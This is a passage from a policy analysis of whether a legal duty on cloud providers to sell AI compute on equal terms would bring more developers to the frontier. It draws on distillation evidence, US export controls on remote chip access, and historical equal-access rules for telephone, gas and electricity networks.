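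A lack of user data has not always kept newcomers out. OpenAI was relatively obscure when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and companies with billions of users had to catch up with it. Meta's billions of users did not prevent Llama 4 from disappointing. User data may matter more now, because the leading developers have records of years of conversations with chatbots and agents, which are closer to what a new model has to learn than search queries or photographs are.

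Agents also need training environments, simulated workplaces such as a copy of a shopping site or a software project with built-in tests. The model attempts a task there and a program checks the result. Startups have begun making these environments for AI developers. An article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* draws on interviews with 18 people at such startups, new labs and frontier developers. A newcomer can therefore buy environments, but it needs compute to use them because a model may attempt each task many times before it learns anything. A leading developer can also design private environments around the jobs its customers bring to it.

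### Three ways to catch up

Epoch AI considers how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. The developer could invent better methods faster than the leaders do, copy their methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Each approach would narrow the gap only if it helped the developer with less compute more than it helped the leaders. For example, a new algorithm that makes everyone's chips twice as productive would leave the gap at tenfold.

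A shortage of chips can encourage invention. DeepSeek devised a way to reduce the memory a model needs to generate text, and a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. A developer with little compute may also take risks that a leader would avoid, because it loses less when a training run fails. But researchers need compute to find out whether an idea works at scale, and some inventions save more compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. It therefore thinks the leaders are more likely to innovate faster.

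That history is weaker evidence than it seems, as Epoch AI partly concedes, because some of these inventions may not have needed much compute. OpenAI also acquired its large supply of compute partly because its early inventions worked. A newcomer with an idea as good as the reasoning model might lead for a while, but no developer can count on having such an idea.

New developers can copy established ones, because researchers talk to one another and change jobs. Competitors can learn that something is possible even from a bare announcement. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only its broad design built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much compute and scored about 80 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with about 90 percent for AlphaFold 2.

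DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, about four months after OpenAI first showed o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, a tenth of its speculative figure for o1. DeepSeek seems to have overcome a tenfold gap in training compute in four months, but OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, by then.

Epoch AI doubts that copying alone can make up for a tenfold gap. A developer that learned a rival's method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it. The leaders can also hire researchers from smaller developers and copy their work, especially if it is published. One economics paper that Epoch AI cites found that a firm's market value rises by 2 or 3 percent when other firms working on similar technology raise their R&D by 10 percent. Market value is a poor guide to model quality, but the figure suggests that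 firms benefit modestly from each other's R&D.

### How much does distillation save?

Distillation favours the follower more clearly, because only a developer with a weaker model has much to gain from a stronger one's answers. DeepSeek tried it with R1 as the teacher and smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family as students. The table shows three students' scores on AIME and MATH, which test mathematics, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

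| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student answered most of the MATH questions correctly, but on GPQA it did little better than guessing, which would score 25 percent. Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but only severalfold for GPQA. A developer can therefore save far more compute if it wants one narrow skill than if it wants to compete with a general model, which requires keeping all of the teacher's abilities.

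Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, and so with about a sixth of the compute. Its developers also improved other parts of the training, so distillation probably accounts for only part of the sixfold saving. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's GPT-5-mini plausibly has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time. The smaller model does worse on questions that require a lot of factual recall.

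Epoch AI guesses from this rather patchy evidence that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it. At the growth rate assumed earlier, a fourfold saving would leave a lag of about four months, close to the actual lag of open-weight models. The remaining gap is hard to close because reasoning models also learn by trial and error, and the follower has to run that training on its own chips.

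### The disputes over distillation

In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. It alleged that MiniMax alone had held at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange contained about 10,000 tokens, MiniMax would have collected at least 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. That would be enough to make a real difference to a model. However, Anthropic competes with all three companies, and how much they gained can't be determined from its accusation.

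Outsiders have looked for traces of distillation in the words that models overuse. One analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this kind of evidence, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have learned from DeepSeek's.

The dispute has reached the US Congress. Chan (2026) gave the testimony *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* in April at a House committee hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Rules aimed at Chinese developers could also affect American newcomers, which may want to use the same shortcut.

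Even a model that anyone can download may come with restrictions. In October 2026, Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, under a licence that also covers the model's outputs. Lambert thinks this makes it legally unclear whether a developer can safely train another model on those outputs. He expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations, but a startup's investors might not want to take the legal risk.

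### Would assured compute bring in the rest?

A supporter of the equal-access duty could reply that talent and data are much easier to get once a developer has secure access to compute. Researchers would rather join a lab that can run their experiments, and Meta could promise its recruits unusually large amounts of compute only because it had the chips. A developer can also use chips to generate synthetic training data, or to train agents in the environments it has bought.

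The reply is strongest for a lab like Reflection, which already has good researchers and could lose them if its provider cut it off. The reply is weaker for a newcomer that still has to build a team. The duty would give that newcomer a right to buy compute on fair terms, while Zuckerberg was offering researchers compute that Meta had already paid for. If fairer prices let a 50-person lab raise its compute from 400 to 500 H100-equivalents per person, few researchers would leave OpenAI for it.

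Automation may eventually make researchers less scarce. In *Gradient-Free Continual Learning*, Hooker (2026) says that concentrated compute and narrow research careers both restrict who can take part in frontier AI, and presents AutoScientist, a system that automates model training. A newcomer with a good system like this could manage with fewer people. But developers might then spend on chips what they now spend on salaries, which would make compute matter even more.

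### Chips or models?

For a developer that only wants to follow the frontier, access to a strong model is a bargain. 刘 reports that Meta charges $20 per million output tokens for Muse Wonder. At that price, 100 billion tokens, the amount MiniMax may have taken from Claude, would cost $2 million. The same money would rent about 50 H100-equivalents for a year at the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX. If a second-tier lab already had enough chips to train on them, 100 billion tokens from one of the world's best models would help it more than any realistic discount on chips.

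Lawmakers could therefore consider requiring model developers to serve every customer and let competitors train on the outputs. CSET treats access to models as a chokepoint separate from compute, because a developer can raise its prices or cut off a company that builds a rival product. But if competitors could copy much of a new model's ability for a few million dollars, its developer would have less reason to spend billions on the research. The developer could also keep its best models private or sell them only inside its own products. Meta already offers Muse Wonder Full mainly to subscribers of its coding tool, and sells other developers direct access only to the weaker Muse Wonder.

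Open-weight models avoid some of these problems, since nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. CSET suggests supporting them with grants and government purchases. If the licence allows it, a newcomer could use such a model to train its own without asking a competitor's permission, but the open-weight model would already be some months behind the frontier.

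## Would foreign rivals gain the most?

Fairer access to chips would still leave most newcomers in the United States and Europe short of customers, senior researchers and many billions of dollars. The leading Chinese developers already have teams that train strong models, and some belong to very rich companies. Advanced chips are the hardest thing for them to get, because the US government restricts exports of these chips to China. These developers could therefore gain the most from a right to rent compute, if it extended to them.

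### Money without chips

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. Tang Jie of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, although he was not talking only about chips.

Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. This is consistent with Liang's view, but both companies are probably short of money as well as chips, since neither has a large older business to pay for more compute. The case that chips are the main limit is much stronger for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the company behind TikTok), which train their own models and make large profits elsewhere.

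Suppose one of these three companies has 100,000 H100-equivalents and another $5 billion that it wants to spend on compute but can't. At the $4.50 an hour that Google agreed to pay SpaceX, it could rent about 127,000 more for a year. That would multiply its compute by 2.3, equivalent to almost four months of progress if effective compute at the frontier grows 14-fold a year. An American newcomer that avoided a 25 percent surcharge would gain about one month.

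In this example, however, the obstacle is the US government, and an equal-access duty restrains only cloud companies. The duty would help Chinese developers when export law allows them to rent compute but a provider refuses or overcharges them. To help them in other cases, Congress would also have to loosen the export controls.

Epoch AI guesses that the gap in ability between American and Chinese developers has stayed about the same so far because the overall gap in compute has too. It thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of the export controls and because China will struggle to make enough advanced chips. Chinese developers could still add to their supply by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud.

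### Renting abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import an Nvidia chip may still be able to use one in Malaysia over the internet. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) describes a rush for such capacity in early November. A major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to secure some, and other companies had asked data centre operators to reserve it for them. Smaller labs were considering approaching South-east Asia's big rental companies. The details come from three unnamed people.

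Chinese internet companies have also spent the past two years building data centres in South-east Asia, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). The total amount of compute is hard to estimate. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that the US Commerce Department did not quantify it when it moved against the practice.

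Chinese developers' demand for foreign computing capacity is good evidence that they want more chips than they can get at home, but it does little to show that they need an equal-access duty. Data centre operators abroad were apparently willing to rent to them. The companies rushing to secure capacity feared new US restrictions, which a duty on cloud companies would not have prevented.

### What US law allows

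US export controls used to barely cover cloud computing. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, concluded that they did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a data centre could therefore let a customer remotely use a chip that nobody could ship to that customer without a licence.

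A new rule changed this on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

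"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, they would take about seven months to do the 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations that Epoch AI estimates for training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and seven years to reach Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips without a licence to run small experiments or a modest product, but a lab that wants to compete at the frontier needs far more.

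The rule counts linked data centres as one. It also covers later changes of use, so an operator that imports chips for Japanese customers needs a licence to switch them to a Chinese customer the next year if doing so would exceed the limit. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes an exemption for the recommendation systems that shopping and social media companies use.

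The rule's effect inside the United States is less clear. Stan says it applies to data centres anywhere, but the licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. A chip that stays in Virginia may fall outside it, and Wiley's lawyers think the rule narrows but does not end the previous freedom to provide remote access. If so, a Chinese developer might still be able to rent chips in an American data centre.

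US chip policy has also moved in both directions within a year. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some direct sales to China easier by replacing a presumption that the government would refuse a licence with a case-by-case review. The November rule is interim and open for public comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS could revise it.

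A statute would be harder to undo. The Remote Access Security Act would bring remote use of controlled chips into export law, but it had not become law by mid-November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), Chinese companies feared that the bill would gain momentum from the scandal that led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign. BIS then acted without waiting for the bill. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that two members of the House of Representatives introduced a different bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

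All these limits depend on knowing who the customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud infrastructure providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, but the Biden administration left office a year later without finalising it. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires narrower checks. Licence applicants must list remote users that are based, or whose parent company is based, in China or seven other named places. The buyer must also screen out unauthorised users.

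### Three versions of the duty

Lawmakers who wanted an equal-access duty would have to decide which customers could claim it. They could ignore nationality, limit the duty to domestic and allied customers, or open it to everyone with exceptions for security.

| Who can claim equal access | Who gains most | How an excluded company might get in |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Chinese companies with money but too few chips | It has no need to |
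| Domestic and allied customers | American newcomers and developers such as Mistral | Through a subsidiary or reseller in an allied country |
| Everyone, with security exceptions | Developers in countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries | Through a reseller, many small orders or a false account of what the chips are for |

A duty that ignored nationality would conflict with the November rule. If Tencent asked an American cloud company for 10,000 chips in Malaysia, the duty would oblige the company to provide them, but the rule would require a licence that the government might refuse. Congress would have to decide which prevailed, and it seems very unlikely to favour Tencent.

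Some of what foreign rivals gained would come from small Western developers, whom the duty is supposed to help. In the earlier example of a cloud company that cuts every request by the same proportion, four customers ask for a total of 165 units and share 100. If a Chinese company asked for another 50, it would get 23 of the 100. The other customers would all get less, with the leader's allocation falling from 55 to 42 and the second-tier lab's from 6 to less than 5.

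Limiting the duty to domestic and allied customers avoids the legal conflict. Chinese companies would then have no right to equal terms, but a cloud company could still choose to serve them wherever export law allowed.

A Chinese developer could try to claim that right by setting up a subsidiary in Tokyo. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that its chip licence requirements apply to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). The November rule uses a similar test, and an equal-access law could copy it. The test would still be hard to apply to a developer that moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore, or to a joint venture in which a Chinese company held 40 percent and supplied the engineers.

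Resellers are harder to stop. A cloud company in an allied country could claim 5,000 chips under the duty and let a Chinese lab use 4,000 of them, while the American provider dealt only with a lawful customer. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to Stan. A duty to serve could make this worse, because providers would have less freedom to turn away customers they distrust. Lawmakers could forbid customers to resell compute obtained under the duty, but this would hurt the many startups whose small cloud providers rent from larger ones.

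An open duty with security exceptions fits current US law best, because the export controls can serve as the exceptions. It would cover developers in India or Brazil without requiring Congress to list allies. It would also cover some Chinese companies. If the exceptions matched the November rule, a Chinese shopping company could demand equal terms for the chips that run its recommendations. The company could also use those chips to train a language model at night, when fewer people are shopping, and a provider could detect this only by monitoring its customers' activity.

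A Chinese lab could also split its orders among many operators. If twenty unconnected operators each rented it 750 H100s, it would have 15,000. The lab could not easily use them together for one big training run, because the chips in such a run have to exchange data constantly. But it could use them to serve customers, generate training data and run small trials. Since final training runs take a minority of R&D compute, scattered chips could do much of a developer's work.

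A cloud company could also use security exceptions as an excuse to shut out rivals. To keep out an Indian competitor, for example, it could claim to suspect a Chinese backer and take months to investigate. The law could reduce this risk by letting only the government decide who falls under an exception, and by making the provider serve the customer unless the government ruled against that customer within, say, 30 days. That would work only if the government had enough staff to rule in time.

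### Developers in allied countries

Developers in Europe, India, Japan and South Korea face no comparable ban, but they have reason to worry about sudden changes in American policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted most of the world into tiers. It favoured 18 allies and partners, including Japan, South Korea and much of western Europe, but not India. *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes how companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get a single authorisation under the rule to build data centres almost anywhere. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally scrapped it in November 2026.

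The rule that scrapped it now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. Nvidia stopped shipments to South-east Asia within days, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026), though Yicai Global describes the halt as temporary. A Japanese or Indian company building a data centre in Malaysia now faces paperwork and delay that Amazon can avoid. The rule is aimed at China, but it therefore also strengthens American cloud companies in South-east Asia.

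Allied developers may have to rent more from American clouds, which would make an equal-access duty more valuable to them. But a duty on Amazon would not protect them if the US government changed the export rules for their country. For that, the law would also have to stop the government from cutting off their supply, and few governments would give up the power to restrict exports in an emergency.

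In Europe, a secure right to compute might help Mistral raise money. But even its record funding round is tiny compared with the leaders' spending, so equal terms would probably only help it follow them more closely.

Japan and South Korea have large industrial groups that could finance a developer, and companies such as Preferred Networks and Naver already train their own models. South Korea also has some bargaining power, because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory that AI chips need. Yet companies in both countries have been able to buy Nvidia's best chips for years, and the strongest models still come from the United States and from China, where developers have had worse access to chips. This suggests that chip access was not the main thing holding Japanese and Korean companies back, and that an equal-access duty would probably not change their position much.

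India has a huge domestic market and many engineers, but its developers have less capital. For them, who the duty covers could matter more than how strong it is. If Congress limited it to allies, using the 2025 list, Indian developers would get nothing. If Congress extended it to developers in every country, with security exceptions, they would have the same rights as Mistral. A startup such as Sarvam AI would still need someone to pay for the chips.

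### Would a stronger China disperse power?

A country whose banks and hospitals run on American models has to trust the companies that make them and the government that regulates those companies. If Chinese developers did get enough compute to match the American leaders, their models would give that country an alternative, and so some bargaining power over price and terms.

The effect would be larger if the Chinese developers kept releasing open-weight models, which neither government could withdraw. Chinese models are already popular with developers elsewhere. Several are among the most used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. But Epoch AI warns that this is misleading because most Claude users probably don't go through OpenRouter.

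Openness is a business decision, however, and companies sometimes reverse it. Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after the success of DeepSeek's R1. More compute could make Chinese developers less open. A lab that lacks the chips to serve many customers loses little by letting others run its models, but with more chips it could charge for access.

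Strengthening China would disperse capability among countries, but less than adding a new power would, as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index roughly illustrates. Suppose the United States has 70 percent of capability, China 25 percent and one other country 5 percent, for an index of 5,550. If China gained 15 points from the United States, the index would fall to 4,650. If a fourth country gained those points instead, the index would fall to 3,900.

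The index also assumes that Chinese developers are as independent of their government as companies elsewhere. Chinese law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and the Communist Party can put heavy pressure on a company that resists. Five Chinese developers might therefore act as one on matters the party cares about. Better models could also help the state censor and watch its citizens, concentrating power within China even as power became more dispersed among countries.

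A defender of the deconcentration argument could reply that the American government directs its companies too. The November rule, which BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, restricts whom American suppliers may serve. The difference is one of degree, but it is large, because American companies can sue their government and criticise it in public, and voters can replace it.

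Many American politicians also see strong frontier AI in China as a danger in itself. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". Courts and regulators can make competing companies in one country slow down, but the United States and China have armies and no common authority above them, so either would have to trust the other to keep a promise to slow down. If Chinese developers drew level, each government might feel less able to wait for safety tests.

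Keeping chips from China may not prevent such a race for long. It gives Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from domestic chip makers, and Epoch AI expects China to become more likely to catch up in chip production over time. If China caught up, the world would have a second supply of advanced chips, and Chinese developers would no longer need equal access to American clouds.

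## What did equal access do to the number of firms in other industries?

American regulators have imposed similar duties on telephone companies, gas pipelines and electricity grids. Ramzanali's essay in Issues in Science and Technology treats older rules of this kind as a model for the cloud. The third premise of the deconcentration argument is that equal access would bring more developers to the frontier, and some of the best evidence for or against it is how the number of firms in those industries changed.

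### Long-distance calls after 1984

Until the 1970s, AT&T had a virtual monopoly on long-distance calls in the United States. It also owned the local telephone companies that served most of the country. Competitors such as MCI and Sprint could carry calls between cities, but they needed local networks at both ends of each call. At the start of 1984, AT&T gave up its local companies to settle an antitrust case. The break-up required those companies to give customers equal access to every long-distance carrier, as the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Finds 80% Prefer Its Service* explains. Customers chose which carrier would handle the calls they dialled with a "1".

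AT&T started well ahead. Its competitors complained that in most areas it automatically kept the customers who didn't choose a carrier. When the main round of voting ended in 1986, a consultant quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Equal Access Voting Ends Sunday* thought the result was closer to AT&T keeping its dominance than to the rout some had predicted.

*Long Distance Market Shares* (Zolnierek, Rangos and Eisner 1998), a report for the Federal Communications Commission, reports 223 carriers with their own long-distance customers at the end of 1987 and 621 at the end of 1996. AT&T's share of long-distance carriers' revenue fell from 90.1 percent in 1984 to 44.5 percent in 1997, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, fell from 8,155 to 2,508. AT&T's revenue rose slightly over those years, but total market revenue more than doubled, and AT&T's competitors received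 more than 90 percent of the growth.

The smallest 576 of the 621 carriers together served less than 3 percent of lines, and the concentration index of 2,508 is about what a market of four equal firms would have. By 2002, 1,072 companies mainly sold long-distance service (FCC 2003), but 625 of them were resellers, which buy capacity from other carriers and sell it under their own names. AT&T, MCI and Sprint still took 70 percent of long-distance carriers' revenue in 2001.

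Equal access produced hundreds of small sellers and a few strong competitors. It helped the two strongest, MCI and Sprint, to grow, but both had been in business before AT&T's break-up.

Customers gained too. The average inflation-adjusted price of a minute of interstate or international calling fell by about 4 percent a year from 1970 to 1983 and by about 10 percent a year from 1983 to 2001. Equal access probably contributed to the faster fall, but technology was also making calls cheaper to carry.

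### Local calls after 1996

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 tried to do the same for local service. It made the established local companies lease parts of their networks to new competitors at prices based on cost. A competitor could lease just the wire into a customer's home, or it could also lease the switching equipment that directs calls and sell local service without building a network.

ALTS, the entrants' trade association, said in December 2000 that more than 300 companies had begun service since the Act, but that only a handful took in more cash than they spent. Institutional Investor's *A Necessary Evil* (2002) reports that at least ten, some of them very large, filed for bankruptcy in 2001, and attributes the failures to operational problems, debt and too many competitors.

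The survivors kept gaining customers until 2005. The table uses figures from the FCC's *Local Telephone Competition* (2008).

| Date | Entrants' share of all lines | Lines using leased network parts | Lines on entrants' own wires | Own lines that used TV cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1999 | 4.3% | 2.0 million | 2.7 million | 0.3 million |
| June 2004 | 17.8% | 19.6 million | 7.5 million | 3.3 million |
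| June 2005 | 19.1% | 19.0 million | 9.1 million | 4.6 million |
| December 2007 | 18.1% | 10.6 million | 11.7 million | 8.4 million |

A federal court struck down part of the FCC's sharing rules in 2004, and the FCC then stopped requiring established companies to lease switching at regulated prices. The number of lines those companies leased out with switching fell from 17.1 million in June 2004 to 5.5 million in December 2007.

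The two largest entrants in the consumer market had been AT&T and MCI, the old long-distance rivals. Local companies descended from the original Bell System bought both. The FCC then counted many of their lines under the established companies instead of the entrants, so part of the decline in the entrants' total reflects these mergers.

The number of entrants is a poor guide to what happened. The number reporting to the FCC rose from 149 in December 2004 to 326 six months later only because the FCC had begun to require reports from small carriers. Under the new requirement, the number rose further to 442 by the end of 2007, while the entrants' total lines fell from 34.0 million to 28.7 million.

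The competition that lasted came mostly from companies that already had their own wires into homes. By the end of 2007, cable television companies' networks carried about 70 percent of the entrants' residential lines. Many people also gave up their landlines for mobile phones. Entrants using leased network parts served about 11 percent of all lines at the peak in June 2004, but they lost much of that business after the regulated price for switching ended.

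### Gas pipelines and electricity grids

Pipeline companies used to buy natural gas from producers and sell it to local gas companies at a single price that included transport. A local company could usually buy only from the one or two pipelines that reached it. In 1985, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate energy networks, issued Order 436, which introduced open access to pipelines for other companies' gas. Order 636 in 1992 made the pipelines separate transport from sales altogether. A pipeline company that still had a gas sales business had to treat outside sellers the same as its own.

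Buyers could then choose among dozens of suppliers in each producing area, according to FERC's *State of the Markets 2000* (2000). The number of market centres, where companies trade gas, rose from 5 in 1992 to 38 in 2000. By mid-1994 the pipelines' own sales had fallen to 3 percent of the gas delivered, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Gas Pipelines' Sales Function Fading Out* reports. But most of the new suppliers were existing producers, and open access gave them a way to deliver their gas. Congress had also removed price controls on producers by then, so the pipeline rules were not the only cause.

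The electricity case resembles cloud computing more closely, because the companies that owned the power lines also owned power stations. *Wholesale Power Markets and Restructuring the U.S. Power Transmission System* (2000) reports that many of these companies refused to carry independent producers' power. When regulators ordered them to carry it, the companies favoured their own power stations whenever the lines were congested. A hyperscaler does something similar if it gives its own AI team first claim on scarce chips.

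FERC's *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-Discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities* (1996), better known as Order 888, required the utilities it covered to publish one set of terms for using their transmission lines and to follow those terms themselves when they traded wholesale power. They also had to get information about spare capacity from the same electronic system as their customers. They could still both run the lines and trade power, so the order was closer to a neutrality rule than to structural separation.

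FERC had let just over 100 companies sell wholesale power at market prices by the mid-1990s, and 866 by May 2000. About 370 of the 866 were investor-owned utilities or utility affiliates, and FERC warned that some companies on its list might have left the business or never been active. Sales are better evidence than this list. Independent power marketers, which buy electricity and resell it, sold 26.5 million megawatt-hours in 1995 and 230 million in 1996, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *EEI Cities Problems With Retail Competition*. Utilities had until July 1996 to file their new terms under Order 888, so part of this growth came before the order could have had much effect.

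At the end of 1999, FERC asked utilities to hand control of their transmission lines to independent regional organisations, partly because Order 888 had not fully secured open access. This supports Narechania and Sitaraman's concern that neutrality is hard to enforce while the owner of a network still competes with its customers.

In long-distance telephony and gas, the network's owner mostly stopped competing. AT&T lost its local companies, and the pipelines almost entirely stopped selling gas. In local telephony, the owners kept competing with the companies that leased from them, and many of the entrants failed. These cases therefore support equal access combined with separating the network's owner from its competitors' business better than they support equal access alone.

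### What Amazon's cloud did for startups

Cheaper computing has already changed who can start a technology company, even though providers had no duty to serve. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power in small amounts that customers could increase as they grew, so software and internet startups no longer had to buy servers before they knew whether anyone wanted their product.

Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, studied how venture capitalists responded. They modeled how investors decide which startups to fund, and tested the model by comparing the parts of the technology industry where the cloud cut the cost of starting a company with the parts where it made less difference. If the cloud changed investing, the change should be greatest where costs fell most.

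They found that investors moved towards "spray and pray", giving a little money and limited supervision to more startups and abandoning more of them. An earlier draft, *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation* (2013), reported that the founders were often young and unproven, and that the pattern was strongest where starting costs had fallen.

A cheap test can make a startup worth funding. For example, a startup might need $5 million and have a 5 percent chance of becoming worth $80 million. Its expected value is $4 million, so investors turn it down. If the cloud lets the founders find out for $500,000 whether the idea works, investors can pay for the test and put in the other $4.5 million only if it succeeds. They would spend $725,000 on average for the same expected value, so they fund the startup. If the test cost $4.5 million, they would spend about $4.5 million on average and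 still turn it down.

Frontier AI tends to be expensive to test. A small training run can show that an idea is promising, but a developer may have to spend a huge amount before it knows whether its model can compete with the best. Ewens and colleagues found that innovation grew disproportionately in areas where startups could learn their prospects quickly and cheaply. Complex technologies, where early experiments cost more and reveal less, became a smaller share of the total. Cheaper computing may therefore have drawn attention away from projects that resemble frontier AI, although the number of such projects could still have grown because the total did.

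The study examines a large fall in costs for every startup. An equal-access duty would mostly remove differences between customers, so it would probably affect new companies less.

### What the successes had in common

In the cases where many firms entered and survived, their main obstacle had been lack of access to the facility that regulators opened. MCI already had lines between cities, and gas producers already had gas, so they had something to sell once they could reach customers.

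Other costs were also modest, at least for the smaller entrants. A reseller of long-distance calls needed customers and a billing system but no national network. A power marketer could trade electricity without owning a power station. Independent producers had to build power stations, but new technology had made smaller and cheaper ones possible. Many local telephone entrants had higher costs and larger debts, and their profits depended on a wholesale price that a court or regulator could change.

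Finally, the facilities had enough room for the newcomers, or their owners could ration them by price. A local telephone wire can carry calls for any long-distance company. Pipelines and power lines do fill up, but Order 636 let customers sell pipeline space they had reserved and did not need. A similar rule for the cloud could help small developers get chips that larger ones had reserved and left idle.

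### Which AI businesses meet these conditions?

An equal-access duty would affect three groups of companies with very different prospects: those that train frontier models, those that run existing models for customers, and those that build applications on these models.

| Business | Is compute the main obstacle? | Are other costs modest? | Is there enough compute, or a workable price? |
|---|---|---|---|
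| Training frontier models | Only partly | No | Supply is short, and pricing favours the richest buyers |
| Serving open-weight models | Usually | Yes | Supply is short, but a small amount is enough to start |
| Building applications | Usually not | Often | Mostly yes |

The comparison with long-distance telephone service fits frontier training worst. Besides compute, newcomers lack money, experienced researchers and data. MCI already had its own network before 1984 and needed better access to customers, whereas most AI newcomers don't have a frontier model to sell.

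Training also uses compute differently from the way a call uses a wire, because a training run can fully occupy thousands of chips for months. While chips are scarce, a cloud company must turn away other work to make room for a large run.

Serving models is a much better fit, because a company can download an open-weight model, rent chips and sell the model's answers, much as a reseller sold long-distance calls. At the $4.50 an hour that Google agreed to pay SpaceX, 1,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $39 million a year, which many investors could afford. Chips are the company's main expense, so a cloud provider could easily put it out of business by charging it 25 percent more than it charged a competitor. Equal prices could therefore let many more of these companies survive.

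New firms would give customers more choice and probably lower prices, but they might not control the models they sold. A hundred companies serving the same Moonshot model would still depend on Moonshot for the next one. An equal-access duty would do more to disperse control if it helped second-tier labs serve their own models, because the revenue could pay for further training.

For most applications, access to the cloud is no longer the main obstacle. An application company can usually pay a model developer for each request and rent very little compute itself. Narechania and Sitaraman describe this market as booming, although a small group of companies controls the underlying technology. An equal-access duty on cloud providers would probably add few application companies, because entry is already easy. The greater risk to these companies is that a model developer raises its prices or copies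 their product, which a duty on the cloud alone would not prevent.

If AI followed the long-distance pattern, equal access would produce many companies that resell or adapt other developers' models. The number of companies that train the strongest models might rise by one or two, most likely because a lab that already has good models and paying customers could grow faster.

### Would forced sharing discourage investment?

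Opponents of such duties argue that companies build less when they have to share what they build. The best-known version of the argument is that the owner of a new network bears the loss if demand is weak, while its competitors can wait and lease the network at a regulated price if demand is strong.

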